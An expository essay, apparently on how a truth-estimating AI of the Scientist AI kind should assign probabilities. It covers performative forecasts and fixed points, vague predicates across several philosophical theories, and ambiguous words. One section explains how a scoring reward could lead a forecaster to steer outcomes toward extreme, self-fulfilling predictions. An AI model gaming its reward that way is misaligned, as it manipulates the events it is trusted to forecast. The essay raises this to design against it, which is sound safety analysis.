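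Suppose traders can buy a share in each of a series of statements, one for each day, that means "My price today is below 80 cents", and the share pays a dollar if the statement is true. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the share would be certain to pay a dollar, so traders would buy it and push the price up. If the price were clearly above 80 cents, the share would be worthless, so traders would sell it and push the price down. The price therefore settles so close to 80 cents that traders can't tell which side it will fall on, and they see an 80% chance that it will fall just below.

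This gives the number 0.8 a meaning, since it matches how often such statements seem to come true, but the number is not a good guide to any particular statement. Anyone with enough computing power can work out the exact price afterwards and check whether the statement was true.

Let S be the statement that a logical inductor's later price for S will be below 0.5. Suppose we ask the inductor today for the probability of S, given that the later price is exactly 0.5. It gives a very low probability, because S would then be false. If the condition is only that the later price is extremely close to 0.5, it gives a probability of roughly 0.5. A deployed Predictor releases an exact number, so a user who sees "0.5" is in the first situation.

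*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, acknowledges that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and that its guarantees apply only in the long run, possibly after a very long time.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Few users will ask about the probability they are about to receive, but the truth of many ordinary statements depends on published forecasts. *Epistemic Paradoxes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the early example of a teacher who announces a surprise test. In 1948, D. J. O'Connor argued that the announcement is self-defeating, because the teacher could have given a surprise test by saying nothing. Other forecasts come true because they are published. Researchers call a forecast performative if publishing it affects the outcome it predicts.

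Suppose that when a truth-estimating AI publishes a probability q of a run on a bank, worried depositors make the actual probability 0.2 + 0.6q. A forecast of 0.2 would then be wrong, because publishing it raises the chance to 0.32. Publishing 0.32 raises it to 0.392. The forecast is consistent with its own effect only if

q = 0.2 + 0.6q,

which gives 0.4q = 0.2 and q = 0.5. A number that a process returns unchanged, like 0.5 here, is a fixed point.

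Scoring rules don't favour this answer. The table gives the expected Brier penalty for several published forecasts.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.218 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

The only self-consistent forecast has the worst expected score. The Brier score rewards honesty when the report can't affect the outcome. Here, an extreme forecast makes the outcome easier to predict, and the resulting gain in score outweighs the penalty for being wrong. LawZero describes a cruder version of the same incentive, in which a Brazilian footballer predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. This incentive is one reason Bengio and colleagues don't allow the consequences of released predictions to serve as a training reward.

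### The consistency constraint

That rule removes the incentive to steer events, but the system still has to decide which number to release. Bengio and colleagues say that a released prediction q for statement y in context x should satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(the system releases q)).

The Predictor must still give the same number after taking into account the effect of releasing it. In the bank example, that number is 0.5. They point out that the Bayesian posterior doesn't need a fixed point, because it depends only on the prior and a fixed set of records. The problem arises when the Scaffold, the software around the Predictor, selects what to release.

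If the outcome's probability changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will equal the probability it leads to. This is because a continuous curve that starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1 has to meet the line where the forecast and the outcome's probability are equal. If people react suddenly at some threshold, there may be no such forecast. Suppose a town will repair its dam if the forecast probability of a flood is 0.5 or more, and the repair lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2. No forecast is then correct, because the probability is 0.8 after any forecast below 0.5 and 0.2 after any other. The user's statement about its own probability has the same structure, with 1 and 0 in place of 0.8 and 0.2.

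In such cases, Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to release the number that comes closest to satisfying the constraint. For the flood, that number is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.3 because the warning lowers the actual chance to 0.2. Releasing 0.5 might be a useful warning, but the system would be releasing a probability that differs from its own estimate.

The Scaffold may also withhold a forecast that satisfies the constraint. The Scientist AI's guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), with and without the release. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.2 if no forecast is released and 0.5 if a forecast of 0.5 is released. Releasing the forecast then raises the log-odds of a bank run by about 1.39. If the designers count a bank run as harm and set the threshold below 1.39, the user gets "noprediction", even though the forecast would have been accurate.

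### Choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts

Now suppose depositors stay calm if the published probability is below 0.5 and panic otherwise, so the chance of a run is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Both 0.1 and 0.9 satisfy the constraint, and both have an expected Brier penalty of 0.09. More evidence about the bank won't help the system choose, because the evidence already supports both conditional claims, that the chance of a run will be 0.1 if the system publishes 0.1 and 0.9 if it publishes 0.9.

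Bengio and colleagues give an example with infinitely many solutions. A marker moves left or right along a line, and the chance that it moves right equals the system's forecast, kept between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct once the system releases it. They show that, under certain assumptions about the prior, a Predictor meeting their neutrality condition can't consistently push the marker towards a chosen point on one side of zero, though it could still push the marker towards zero.

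The expected penalty for a self-consistent forecast q is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at 1/2 but only 0.1875 at 1/4 or 3/4. A Scaffold that chose the forecast with the best expected score would therefore push the marker in one direction just to make the marker's movement more predictable.

Bengio and colleagues instead require the Scaffold to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. One acceptable criterion is to prefer the solution with the lower predicted probability of harm, which would favour 0.1 for the bank, and few people would object to that. But suppose voters like to back a winner, so that forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 for the same candidate would each come true. To apply the same criterion, someone would have to decide which election result is more harmful.

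In these cases, the number the Scaffold releases is still an accurate probability conditional on its release. Choosing between the numbers is a decision about which outcome to make more likely, not an estimate, because no fact about the bank or the voters makes one of them the right forecast before the release. The Predictor could report both solutions, or estimate the chance of a run if the system publishes nothing. That chance can have a single value, but the estimate may stop being accurate if depositors hear it.

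## Vague predicates and borderline cases

"That man is tall" is clearly true of some men and clearly false of others, but for some the question stays open even after someone has measured them. Those men are borderline cases of "tall", and a word is vague if it has borderline cases or could have them. Kit Fine (1975) remarks in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that "bald" would still be vague in a world where everyone had either a full head of hair or none at all.

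Fine describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning, which he distinguishes from generality, ambiguity and a lack of possible knowledge. "That man is over 150 cm" is general, because it covers many heights, but precise. "Child" is ambiguous between a son or daughter of any age and a young person, and a speaker can say which they meant. Nobody can settle whether a man of 183 cm is tall that way. Measuring a man gives us his height but leaves "tall" vague. Naming a comparison group doesn't remove the vagueness either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" is vague.

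Vague words give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Imagine a row of 401 men. The first is 200 cm tall, and each of the others is a millimetre shorter than the man before him.

1. The first man is tall.
2. If any man in the row is tall, so is the next man.
3. Therefore the last man, at 160 cm, is tall.

The conclusion is false and the reasoning looks valid, so premise 2 seems to be false. But in classical logic, denying premise 2 means accepting that somewhere in the row a tall man stands next to a man who is a millimetre shorter and not tall. Most people find that hard to believe. Theories of vagueness differ on whether this sharp line exists, and the answer affects what a probability for "That man is tall" could mean.

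### One photograph, three theories

Suppose a truth-estimating AI sees a photograph of a man and estimates his height at 180 cm, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 4 cm. It then has to assign a probability to "That man is tall".

On the first theory, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, there is a sharp threshold for "tall" and nobody knows where it is. Say the system's estimate of the threshold has a mean of 183 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm. The man is tall if his height is at least the threshold. If the errors in the height and threshold estimates are independent, his height minus the threshold has a mean of −3 cm and a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 cm, so the probability that he is tall is about 0.27.

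On supervaluation, "tall" has a set of admissible readings rather than one hidden threshold. Suppose these readings put the threshold anywhere from 178 to 188 cm. The statement is then true if the man is at least 188 cm, which has a probability of 0.02, and false if he is under 178 cm, which has a probability of 0.31. The remaining 0.67 is the probability that it is neither. *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines* (Lawry, 2015) represents such cases with a lower number, the probability that the statement is true (here 0.02), and an upper number, the probability that it is not false (here 0.69).

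The remaining theory gives statements degrees of truth. Say "That man is tall" has degree 0 for heights up to 178 cm and degree 1 from 188 cm, and rises evenly in between, so that a man of 181 cm is tall to degree 0.3. The philosopher Nicholas Smith holds that a person's credence should be the expected degree of truth. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, writes his formula as

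P(w₁) × S(w₁) + … + P(wₙ) × S(wₙ),

where P(w) is the credence that w is the actual world and S(w) is the statement's degree of truth in w. If a man were equally likely to be 181 or 185 cm, the credence would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. For the man in the photograph, averaging over all the heights he might have gives 0.28.

The 0.27 and the 0.28 are close because both are averages of similar curves over the same possible heights. In Williamson's case, the curve gives the chance that the threshold is at or below a given height, which is 0.16 at 180 cm, 0.50 at 183 cm and 0.84 at 186 cm. The other curve gives the degree of truth, which is 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 at those heights. If Williamson's threshold were equally likely to be anywhere from 178 to 188 cm, the two curves would be identical.

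The two numbers still measure different things. The 0.27 is the chance that the man is tall. The 0.28 is an average degree of truth, and on that theory the chance that "That man is tall" is completely true is only 0.02.

### After measuring the man

Now suppose someone measures the man and he is exactly 183 cm. The system knows everything about his height that could matter.

On Williamson's theory, the probability becomes 0.5, and all the remaining uncertainty is about the threshold. The degree theory also gives 0.5, but no uncertainty remains, because the system knows that the statement is half true. On supervaluation, the statement is certainly neither true nor false, so the lower number is 0 and the upper number is 1.

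The measurement therefore widens the range from 0.02–0.69 to 0–1. A user who saw "between 0 and 1" would probably conclude that the system had no information about the man, even though it had just received his exact height.

The ends of the range are also vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses higher-order vagueness, where "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own. 178 cm is no more clearly the lowest admissible threshold than 183 cm is the correct one. If the admissible thresholds ran from 177 to 189 cm instead, the range for the photograph would be about 0.01 to 0.77.

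### "Tall and not tall"

The theories disagree more sharply about "That man is tall and not tall". On Williamson's theory, it is false wherever the threshold is. Supervaluation also gives it 0, because it is false on every admissible reading. But degree theories usually give "A and B" the lower of the degrees of A and B. At 183 cm, "tall" and "not tall" are both true to degree 0.5, so "tall and not tall" is also true to degree 0.5.

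| | Hidden threshold | Supervaluation | Degrees of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tall", from the photograph | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.69 | 0.28 |
| "Tall", at exactly 183 cm | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| "Tall and not tall", from the photograph | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| "Tall and not tall", at exactly 183 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, repeat Williamson's example against the rule that an "and" statement is as true as the less true of its two halves. At some moment as a man drifts off to sleep, "He is awake" and "He is asleep" are equally true. The rule then makes "He is awake and he is asleep" just as true as either half, although being awake excludes being asleep. In a similar case from Keefe, people readily agree that a patch of colour on the border between red and orange is "red or orange", but on the degree theory this can be no truer than the truer of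 its two halves.

Other examples favour the rule. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, describes a coin that is borderline shiny and another that is borderline old. You half-believe that the first is shiny and half-believe that the second is old. If these were independent chances, your credence that the first is shiny *and* the second is old should be 0.25, but half-believing the combination seems at least as reasonable. Similarly, someone who is borderline bald, borderline thin and borderline nice doesn't seem to be a much worse case of "bald and thin and nice" than of "bald".

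Experimental evidence on how people judge such sentences is limited. *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases* (Lawry, 2014) describes a study by David Ripley in which participants saw images of a circle and a square at various distances from each other. They rated how far they agreed with sentences such as "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square". Participants were more willing to accept these contradictions when the distance was a borderline case of "near", though Lawry calls the results somewhat inconclusive.

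The rule of taking the lower degree predicts this, since "near and not near" is truest in the middle of the series. On the other two theories, agreement should be equally low for every image, provided that people take the sentence literally. They may not, because "It is and it isn't" commonly means that something is near by one standard and far by another, or that it's a borderline case, and neither is a contradiction.

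Judgements of simple sentences are even less decisive. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* describes an early proposal by the French mathematician Émile Borel to replace the sudden step from "not a heap" to "heap" with a smooth curve of people's judgements. A smooth curve for "tall" fits all three theories, because people might have different guesses about a hidden threshold, choose different admissible readings, or be responding to how true the statement is. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports Diana Raffman's finding that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. This suggests competent speakers don't have to treat any particular shade as borderline, but it doesn't show that the minority have found a line everyone else has missed.

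### Is there a hidden threshold?

The main argument for a hidden threshold needs very little beyond classical logic. Hartry Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, calls it Williamson's puzzle:

1. Either Joe is rich or Joe is not rich.
2. If Joe is rich, it is a determinate fact that he is. If he is not rich, it is a determinate fact that he isn't.
3. So there is a determinate fact about whether Joe is rich.

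The same argument would work for any question, such as Field's example of whether chocolate ice cream is better than coffee ice cream. Williamson accepts the conclusion for vague words. Someone who rejects it can deny step 1, as degree theorists do when they say that "rich or not rich" is only half true. Or they can accept step 1 and deny step 2, as Field does.

Field finds a hidden fact about Joe's wealth "beyond belief". He accepts that there may be facts nobody could ever discover, such as facts about the interior of a black hole, but he objects that Williamson's theory blurs the difference between questions with undiscoverable answers and questions with no answer. That difference has mattered in science. The physicists Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no experiment could show whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but Lorentz thought there was a fact about it and Einstein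 didn't.

This seems to describe correctly how most people think about "rich", but it doesn't refute Williamson's view. He can reply that denying premise 2 of the sorites implies a sharp line, and that to avoid the line his opponents have to change either logic or the link between truth and determinate fact.

A hidden threshold is convenient for a truth-estimating AI because the Scientist AI design already makes every statement true or false in each possible world. "A man of 183 cm is tall" would be true in some worlds and false in others, as if each world had its own threshold. The Predictor could learn how to weight the thresholds from how people use "tall". Lawry regards such uncertainty as a normal part of knowing a language, because no central authority decides where "short" begins and speakers have only each other's usage to learn from. But he thinks vagueness involves more than this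 uncertainty. If a witness tells a court that a suspect was short, the statement is clearly true at some heights and might be perjury at others. At heights in between, it is not clearly true, but the witness could say it without committing perjury. Someone who knew the suspect's height and everything about how people use "short" could still be sure that he was a borderline case.

In the similar case of the open future, the system could treat a coin toss as already settled in every world without much harm, because the coin eventually lands. No later event settles the threshold for "tall". If Williamson is wrong, the system's 0.27 is only the weighted share of worlds whose threshold is no higher than the man's height. That share is worth reporting only if there is a good reason for the weights.

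### Degrees that behave like probabilities

Some philosophers use the weights without assuming a hidden threshold. Iacona and Iaquinto treat admissible readings like possible futures, so a statement's value is the total weight of the readings on which it is true. These values also obey the axioms of probability. With equal weights on the thresholds from 178 to 188 cm, "A man of 183 cm is tall" gets 0.5 and "A man of 183 cm is tall and not tall" gets 0. One can interpret the 0.5 as a degree of truth or as a measure of how reasonable it is to accept the statement. The second interpretation is compatible with both Williamson's theory and the opposite view that vague statements are never true or false.

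The philosopher Dorothy Edgington reached a similar position earlier. She calls a statement's closeness to clear truth its verity, and Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains how verities combine. Suppose Tim is 183 cm and Tek is 182 cm, and "Tim is tall" has verity 0.5 while "Tek is tall" has verity 0.4. The conditional verity of "Tek is tall" given "Tim is tall" is the verity "Tek is tall" would have if we decided to count Tim as tall. That decision rules out every threshold for tallness above 183 cm. If all thresholds have equal weight, Tek passes four-fifths of those that remain, so the conditional verity is 0.8. "Tim and Tek are both tall" then has verity 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

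"Tek is tall and Tim is not" gets verity 0, because anyone who counts Tek as tall must also count Tim, who is taller, as tall. A rule that gives a conjunction the lower of its two parts' degrees would assign it min(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4, the same value as "Tim and Tek are both tall". MacFarlane uses a similar pair to show how badly that rule can go wrong.

Edgington's theory also explains why the sorites seems convincing. In the row of men, we can replace premise 2 with 400 premises of the form "It is not the case that this man is tall and the next man isn't". For each pair of neighbours between 188 and 178 cm, the premise has verity 0.99, because one-hundredth of the weight is on thresholds that fall between the two men. Edgington shows that in a valid argument, the conclusion's verity can't fall short of 1 by more than the sum of the premises' shortfalls. Here 100 shortfalls of 0.01 add up to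 1, so the conclusion can have verity 0 even though every premise has a verity of at least 0.99.

Keefe objects that this explanation doesn't work for the short version of the paradox. Its general premise, "If any man in the row is tall, so is the next man", has verity 0, since every threshold between 178 and 188 cm makes it false for some pair of neighbours. But people find it just as convincing as the separate premises, and Edgington can't explain this by saying that it is nearly true. Keefe also doubts that people believe the general premise because they have checked its instances. They seem to believe it because they think a millimetre is too small a difference to matter, and that reason supports the general premise directly.

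Another question is what fixes the weights. Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington doesn't say what verities derive from or why they should be probabilities, and they try to derive verities from how our concepts relate to each other in a conceptual space. The choice of weights changes the value of "tall" at exactly 180 cm, which is 0.20 with equal weights and 0.16 with weights that cluster around 183 cm, like Williamson's curve. Keefe prefers supervaluation and allows such weights as an occasionally useful tool, but she denies that they are degrees of truth.

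### Keefe's criticism of expected truth value

Smith's theory distinguishes degrees of truth from probabilities. *Nicholas JJ Smith* (Williams 2011), a review of Smith's book, describes how he defines vagueness by closeness. "Tall" is vague because "He is tall" is very similar in respect of truth when said of two men of very similar height. Smith wants a single notion of credence to cover both vagueness and missing information. He argues that a person can't tend to act on the same statement with two different strengths in the same circumstances. If you are unsure how dangerous a barking dog is, partly because you don't know the dog and partly because "dangerous" is vague, you still have to settle on one response, such as backing away slowly or running.

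Keefe replies that Smith's formula combines something subjective, how likely a person thinks each world is, with something objective, how true the statement is in each world. If everyone knows that a man is 183 cm, the formula gives everyone a credence of 0.5 in "He is tall". But in Keefe's example, Bob is a little more generous with the word "tall" than Cam is, and it would be natural to say that Bob has the higher credence.

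Replacing the real degree of truth with a person's estimate of it might repair the formula. Bob might think the degree rises from 0 to 1 between 176 and 186 cm, and Cam that it does so between 180 and 190 cm. Their credences at 183 cm would then be 0.7 and 0.3. Keefe acknowledges that a proper measure would need to include such judgements. The repaired number would combine uncertainty about the man, uncertainty about the word, and partial truth.

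Her other objections concern action. Someone who wants coffee may have no desire for a drink halfway between coffee and tea, and the desire need not grow steadily as the drink gets closer to coffee. Smith also says that people shouldn't bet on borderline statements, because nobody could settle the bet. So a credence of 0.5 in "A man of 183 cm is tall" shouldn't guide your betting the way a credence of 0.5 in a coin toss should. Keefe concludes that the combined number is of little use to someone who doesn't know what went into it. This objection matters most for a truth-estimating AI, since a user who sees only "0.5" doesn't know what went into the number.

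### Credences that sum to less than 1

Field keeps classical logic and gives up axiom 3. He thinks it is misguided even to speculate about whether a borderline man is tall, and that a credence of 0.5 in each answer would misrepresent this attitude. Field proposes that your credence in a vague statement should be your probability that it is *determinately* true:

Q(A) = P(it is determinate that A).

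For the man in the photograph, with the same limits of 178 and 188 cm, Q("tall") is 0.02 and Q("not tall") is 0.31. Their sum is 0.67 short of 1, and this shortfall is the probability that he is a borderline case. "Tall or not tall" still has credence 1, because it is determinately true whatever his height. If he is known to be exactly 183 cm tall, the credences in "tall" and "not tall" are both 0. If you are certain that there are no borderline cases, the shortfall disappears and Q obeys the ordinary probability axioms.

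Field uses this to explain what it means to regard a question as having no determinate answer. You regard it that way to the extent that your credences in the statement and its negation add up to less than 1. He treats the probability function P as a fiction that helps to construct Q, so he doesn't have to say that you also have an ordinary credence of 0.27.

One drawback is that Q("tall") is 0 for both a man of 183 cm and a man of 160 cm. Q("not tall") is 0 for the first man and 1 for the second, so a system would have to report both credences to distinguish them. Field mentions using a pair of numbers, or the interval from Q(A) to 1 − Q(not A), which for the photograph is again 0.02 to 0.69. Even the pair does not distinguish a man of 179 cm from one of 187 cm. Both are borderline and get 0 and 0, although most people would more readily call the second man tall.

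Credences can also add up to less than 1 because of missing evidence, with no vagueness involved. Mahtani, in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, asks for your credence that her neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in her kitchen cupboard. You might say 0.352, but you could just as easily have said 0.353. Many philosophers would represent your opinion by a set of probability functions, giving sardines anything from, say, 0.2 to 0.8. The lowest value for "sardines" is then 0.2 and the lowest value for "no sardines" is also 0.2, which add up to only 0.4. (Mahtani's own suggestion is that the word "credence" is vague, and that supervaluation should apply to sentences about what your credence is.)

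Field shows that such lower probabilities follow different rules from his credences. His credences always satisfy

Q(A or B) ≥ Q(A) + Q(B) − Q(A and B).

Let A be "This fair coin will land heads" and let B be "The coin will land heads if and only if the neighbour has sardines". The coin is independent of what is in the cupboard, so A and B each have probability 0.5 on every function in the set. "A and B" is true only if the coin lands heads and there are sardines, so its lowest probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. "A or B" is false only if the coin lands tails and there are sardines, so its lowest probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Under Field's rule, it would have to be at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9.

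A range from 0.2 to 0.8 can therefore mean that evidence is missing or that the case may be borderline, and the range alone doesn't show which. More evidence affects the two cases differently. Opening the cupboard would reduce the range for sardines to a single value, while measuring the man at 183 cm widened the range for "tall" as far as it could go.

### A separate kind of partial belief

Stephen Schiffer thinks that vagueness produces a different attitude from ordinary uncertainty. He starts from the observation that vagueness typically comes with a kind of partial belief, as Wright (2006) explains in *Vagueness-Related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*. In *The things we mean* (2003), Schiffer distinguishes standard partial belief, which should obey the axioms of probability, from vagueness-related partial belief, which need not. Someone who half-believes that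 a coin landed heads thinks there is a fact about how it landed but doesn't know what it is, whereas someone who half-believes that a man of 183 cm is tall feels pulled both ways. Schiffer explains the difference by saying that the two attitudes follow different rules, as the example of the shiny and old coins suggests. He can't explain it by saying that there is no fact about whether the man is tall, because he wants to use vagueness-related partial belief to explain what that means.

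In MacFarlane's example, John thinks there is a 0.3 chance that Mary is 6'4" and clearly tall, and a 0.3 chance that she is 4'8" and clearly not. He also thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she is 5'8", in which case he would believe to degree 0.5 that she is tall, and a 0.2 chance that she is 5'10", in which case he would believe it to degree 0.8. His standard partial beliefs that she is tall and that she is not tall are 0.3 each. His vagueness-related partial belief that she is tall is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26, and that she is not tall is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14. The four degrees of belief add up to 1, as Schiffer requires.

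Applied to the photograph, the same method gives standard beliefs of 0.02 in "tall" and 0.31 in "not tall", and vagueness-related beliefs of 0.25 in "tall" and 0.42 in "not tall". The two figures for "tall" add up to Smith's 0.28 (with rounding), so Schiffer keeps separate the two components that Smith combines into one number.

The difficulty is in combining statements. MacFarlane adds a man, Frank, who might be bald. John's standard beliefs about whether Frank is bald are 0.2 and 0.2, and his vagueness-related beliefs are 0.39 and 0.21. MacFarlane then applies the rules from Schiffer's own examples to "Frank is bald and Mary is tall". The four results add up to 0.97, which breaks Schiffer's basic law that they add up to 1. MacFarlane still finds the idea of two dimensions of belief compelling, but he says that Schiffer has only hinted at the rules, and the whole distinction depends on them.

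### What betting and accuracy arguments show

The usual Dutch book argument assumes that either a bet on "tall" or a bet on "not tall" must pay out. Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, extends the argument to several non-classical logics. As Lawry explains the result, any bet depends on a rule that determines which statements pay out in each possible situation. To avoid a sure loss, your price for a bet on a statement must equal your probability of being in a situation where it pays out. Whether these prices obey the ordinary probability axioms depends on the payout rule.

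Suppose a ticket on "tall" pays a dollar only if the man is tall on every admissible reading. The right price is 2 cents, and a similar ticket on "not tall" should sell for 31 cents. A bettor who buys both for 33 cents has no guaranteed profit, because there is a 0.67 chance that neither pays. Field's credences are therefore safe from a Dutch book under this payout rule. If the ticket on "tall" instead pays a dollar whenever "tall" is not false, the right price is 69 cents.

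*Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions* (Milne, 2009) considers bets whose payouts depend on intermediate truth values. In the simplest version, a ticket pays 50 cents if the statement is half true. The fair price for "tall" is then 28 cents, which is Smith's expected degree of truth. This works for logics in which the values of "A and B" and "A or B" add up to the same total as the values of A and B. Taking the lower degree for "and" and the higher for "or" meets that condition. For the photograph, "tall and not tall" costs 18 cents and "tall or not tall" costs 82 cents. These prices add up to a dollar, as do the 28 cents for "tall" and the 72 cents for "not tall". Keefe doubts that anyone could run such a market, because nobody could settle how true the statement was.

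Arguments from accuracy have the same structure. The philosopher James Joyce argued that if your credences break the axioms, some other credences are closer to the truth however things turn out. Williams shows that the core of this argument still holds without the assumption that every statement is simply true or false. The table shows the effect by comparing Field's credences of 0.02 and 0.31 with 0.355 and 0.645, which split the missing 0.67 equally between "tall" and "not tall". It adds up the Brier penalties for both statements.

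| How things turn out | Penalty for 0.02 and 0.31 | Penalty for 0.355 and 0.645 |
|---|---|---|
| "Tall" is true | 1.06 | 0.83 |
| "Not tall" is true | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Neither is true, and both count as 0 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

If the third row is impossible, some alternative does better than Field's credences whatever happens, so keeping them would be irrational. If the row is possible, Field's credences do much better in it, and no alternative beats them in all three rows.

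Neither kind of argument can show which rows or payouts are right, because each theory of vagueness recommends credences that avoid a sure loss by its own standard. Anyone who trains or grades a truth-estimating AI on vague statements must therefore decide how to score borderline cases. With the same beliefs about the man's height, the AI minimises its expected Brier penalty by answering 0.02 if borderline cases count as 0, 0.69 if they count as 1, and 0.28 if they count in proportion to their degree of truth.

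## Ambiguous words and essentially contested concepts

Unlike vagueness, ambiguity usually disappears once the speaker says which sense of a word they meant. Suppose an engineer on a building site beside a marsh writes "The crane will be gone by Friday". There is a tower crane on the site and a crane nesting in the marsh. A truth-estimating AI that can't ask the engineer which one she means has to allow for both meanings.

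### Averaging over readings

The usual method is to apply the law of total probability to the possible readings of the sentence. If the readings of a sentence s are r₁ to rₙ, then

P(s) = P(r₁) × P(s is true | r₁) + … + P(rₙ) × P(s is true | rₙ).

Say the system gives a weight of 0.7 to the machine, since engineers write about machines more often than birds, and 0.3 to the bird. The hire contract for the machine ends on Thursday, so on that reading the statement has a probability of 0.9. The bird has eggs to look after, so on the other reading the probability is 0.1. The mixture is

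0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66.

The 0.66 is the probability that the engineer said something true. She meant one of the two cranes, and that crane will either have gone by Friday evening or not, so the 0.66 estimates a real truth value. But it isn't much use to anyone, because a contractor who needs the space on Friday wants the probability for the machine, which is 0.9, and a birdwatcher wants the 0.1 for the bird. Asking the engineer which crane she meant would also improve the system's score, by reducing its expected Brier penalty from 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.22, to 0.09.

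The calculation only works if the word keeps the same sense throughout. "The crane will be gone and the crane will not be gone" has probability 0 under the axioms, yet someone could say it truthfully on Friday if the first "crane" meant the machine at the building site and the second meant the bird in the marsh.

This is a problem for the Scientist AI design, where each statement names one variable. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn a single shared representation for a fact and for the content of people's claims about it, because the same words name both. That works for "The Earth orbits the Sun". But if a foreman reports "The crane is gone" and a birdwatcher reports "The crane is not gone", both can be right, and a system with one variable for "The crane is gone" would have to conclude that one of them is wrong. The system needs a variable for each crane, and a latent variable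 for which crane each speaker meant.

### Semantic coverage

Bengio and colleagues require what they call semantic coverage for such cases. A Predictor has semantic coverage for a family of queries if it never confidently rules out the intended reading unless the data logically justify doing so. Any remaining doubt about the interpretation has to appear as uncertainty in the answer. This requirement is part of their definition of an accurate Predictor, so a system that matched its training target closely but kept misreading the questions would not count as accurate.

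For the engineer's message, an answer of 0.66 meets the requirement, but 0.9 does not. Here, an answer of q implies a weight of (q − 0.1)/0.8 on the machine, so an answer of 0.9 gives the bird no weight. A user can't tell from the number alone that the system ignored the bird, because 0.9 would be a good answer to a question that mentioned the tower crane.

The design assumes semantic coverage, which Bengio and colleagues support with informal arguments, such as that existing language models are evidently skilled with language. One test they propose compares the Predictor's answers across translations, but this is harder to set up when a word is ambiguous. The French word "grue" covers both the machine and the bird, so the French version of the engineer's message should also get 0.66. A German translator has to choose between "Kran" and "Kranich", which makes the right answer 0.9 or 0.1.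 A test that required the same number in German would penalize a system that had understood the sentence correctly.

The definition also assumes that there is an intended reading. The engineer had one, but people often use words without having decided how they apply to unusual cases.

### Uploaded people and the end of humanity

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), argued that Bayesian reasoning is misleading partly because it treats propositions as simply true or false. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth replied in the comments that most of Ngo's examples show only that people interpret words differently in different contexts. If someone says a shop is 500 metres away and it is 520, the error is 20 metres, and Wentworth saw no need to express that error as a degree of truth.

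Ngo answered with a harder example. A friend with no interest in futuristic technology says "humanity will be extinct in 100 years". The friend has never considered whether this includes a future in which genetic engineering has turned people into a different species, or one in which everyone has been uploaded, so that human minds run on computers and no living human bodies remain. Ngo concluded that no fact determines whether the original claim covers these possibilities. If you raised them, the friend might say that some were obviously included and have no idea about others, and some answers would depend on how you phrased the question.

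Wentworth proposed treating the meaning of the friend's sentence as a latent variable. The words, the conversation and anything the friend says later are evidence about it. He accepted that someone who knew the complete physical state of the world could still be somewhat uncertain about the variable. When Ngo asked what would resolve that uncertainty, Wentworth said that nothing would.

He compared it to the temperature of an ideal gas. In the standard model of such a gas, particle velocities follow a normal distribution whose variance is proportional to the temperature. Someone who measures every particle's velocity can estimate the temperature very accurately, but a little uncertainty remains even if there is nothing else in the world to measure. With N particles moving in three dimensions, the relative uncertainty is roughly √(2/(3N)), or about 8% for 100 particles and about one part in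 a trillion for a mole of gas.

The comparison shows that leftover uncertainty is mathematically legitimate, but the amount can vary widely. Suppose the probability is 0.05 that no human minds of any kind exist in 2124, 0.10 that only uploaded people exist, and 0.85 that living human bodies still exist. If "extinct" means that no human minds remain, the friend's claim has a probability of 0.05. If it means that no living human bodies remain, the probability is 0.15. Weighting the two readings equally gives 0.10.

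Suppose that in 2124 everyone has been uploaded. The claim is false on the first reading and true on the second, so the mixture is 0.5, and no further discovery can change it. If the system had started with a weight of 0.3 on the second reading, the mixture would stay at 0.3. With the gas, as Wentworth pointed out, almost any reasonable starting assumption leads to nearly the same temperature, because the measurements outweigh it. But two systems that started with different weights for "extinct" could agree on every physical fact, including everything in the friend's brain, and still give different answers indefinitely.

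### What the weights could measure

The weights would have a clear meaning if they predicted what the friend would say. "Asked whether uploaded people count, the friend would say no" is a claim about a person, and there can be evidence for or against it. But its probability depends on the question's wording, and it is a probability about the friend's answer, much as a poll about the best colour tells us about the people polled. The weights could also record how often competent listeners interpret the sentence each way, which is another fact about people.

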